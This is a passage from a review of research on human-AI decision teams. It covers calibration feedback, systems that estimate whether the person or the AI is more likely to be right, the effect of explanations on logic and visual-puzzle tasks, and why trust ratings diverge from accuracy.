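The AI's advice may have contributed little to the feedback group's better results. People in that group were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, and their final accuracy was not significantly higher. They also did no better than the others at choosing correctly when they disagreed with the AI. The feedback session gave them 20 extra practice questions with answers, so they may just have become better at predicting incomes. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same practice and show only one group how well its confidence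 matched its results.

When people disagreed with the AI, feedback made them more likely to go with whichever of the two was more confident, much as maximum confidence slating (MCS) does. People given feedback made fewer errors than the other group when the AI's confidence matched the outcome, and more errors when it didn't. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before calibrating people. Otherwise the training may teach people to defer to an AI whose confidence is misleading.

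The effect of training may also fade. Cheatle and Banks (2026) report that cognitive offloading, or letting an AI do some of one's thinking, impairs confidence calibration in human-AI teams (*Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*). If so, people might need to repeat the training after using an AI for a while.

### Letting the system judge who is more likely to be right

A system can estimate each person's chance of being right instead of relying on their self-confidence. Ma, Lei and colleagues tested this in *Who Should I Trust* (2023), again with income predictions. Each person first made 20 predictions alone. The system guessed the rules they were using and let them correct its guesses. For each new case, it applied the rules to similar past cases and used the share of correct answers to estimate the person's chance of being right.

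The researchers used these estimates in three ways. They showed people in one group their own estimated chance of being right and the AI's. People in a second group had to answer first when they were more likely to be right, and saw the AI's answer first when the AI was more likely to be right. For a third group, the researchers hid the AI's answer, but not its explanation, when the person was more likely to be right.

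| What people saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both partners' chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Order set by who was more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden when the person was more likely to be right | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so with all three methods the teams scored higher than either the person or the AI alone. The evidence is strongest for changing the order, the only method that did significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence (p = 0.027, against p = 0.078 for the other two). It also means people don't have to compare two probabilities.

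When the AI's answer was hidden, people got used to working without it and made less use of correct advice that came with low confidence. When both estimates were shown, about a quarter of people ignored them. Some doubted that a system could estimate their ability. Their doubt was reasonable, since the estimates came from only 20 predictions and a set of rules, and a wrong estimate could lead someone to abandon a right answer. The method would also be hard to apply to images or to driving a robot, where people can't easily write down the rules they follow.

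### Matching the support to the task

Explanations can help where confidence scores don't, but this depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who read the language model's explanations of its answers to the logic questions were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the model alone and 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. They agreed with 89% of the model's right answers, compared with 63% for people without explanations. They also found the correct answer more often when the model was wrong (48% against 28%). Explanations written by experts helped much less, bringing accuracy to 55.5%.

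On visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing piece of a pattern, they were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answers made no significant difference.

The probabilities contained information that people failed to use. A rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's, would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw those probabilities. But this estimate reused those people's answers, so the rule would need a trial of its own.

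We can't tell why explanations worked for logic but not for patterns. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument more easily than a description of a picture, but the two experiments also used different AIs. Each person answered only ten questions, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other questions. A developer would have to test the options on the actual task.

### Trust is a separate result

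These gains in accuracy came without a clear change in trust. In *Who Should I Trust*, accuracy differed significantly between the methods, but people's ratings of their trust in the AI did not. On the logic questions, people who read the model's explanations rated their trust at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for those who saw probabilities. This difference was not significant, even though accuracy differed by 25 points.

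Asking people how useful the AI is doesn't work much better. In their puzzle experiment, Fregosi and colleagues had participants rate the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. Advice whose confidence matched its correctness averaged 2.21 and other advice averaged 2.09, although the matched advice improved accuracy far more. The confidence label made a much bigger difference to the ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. A developer who relied on such ratings could raise them just by making the AI sound more confident.
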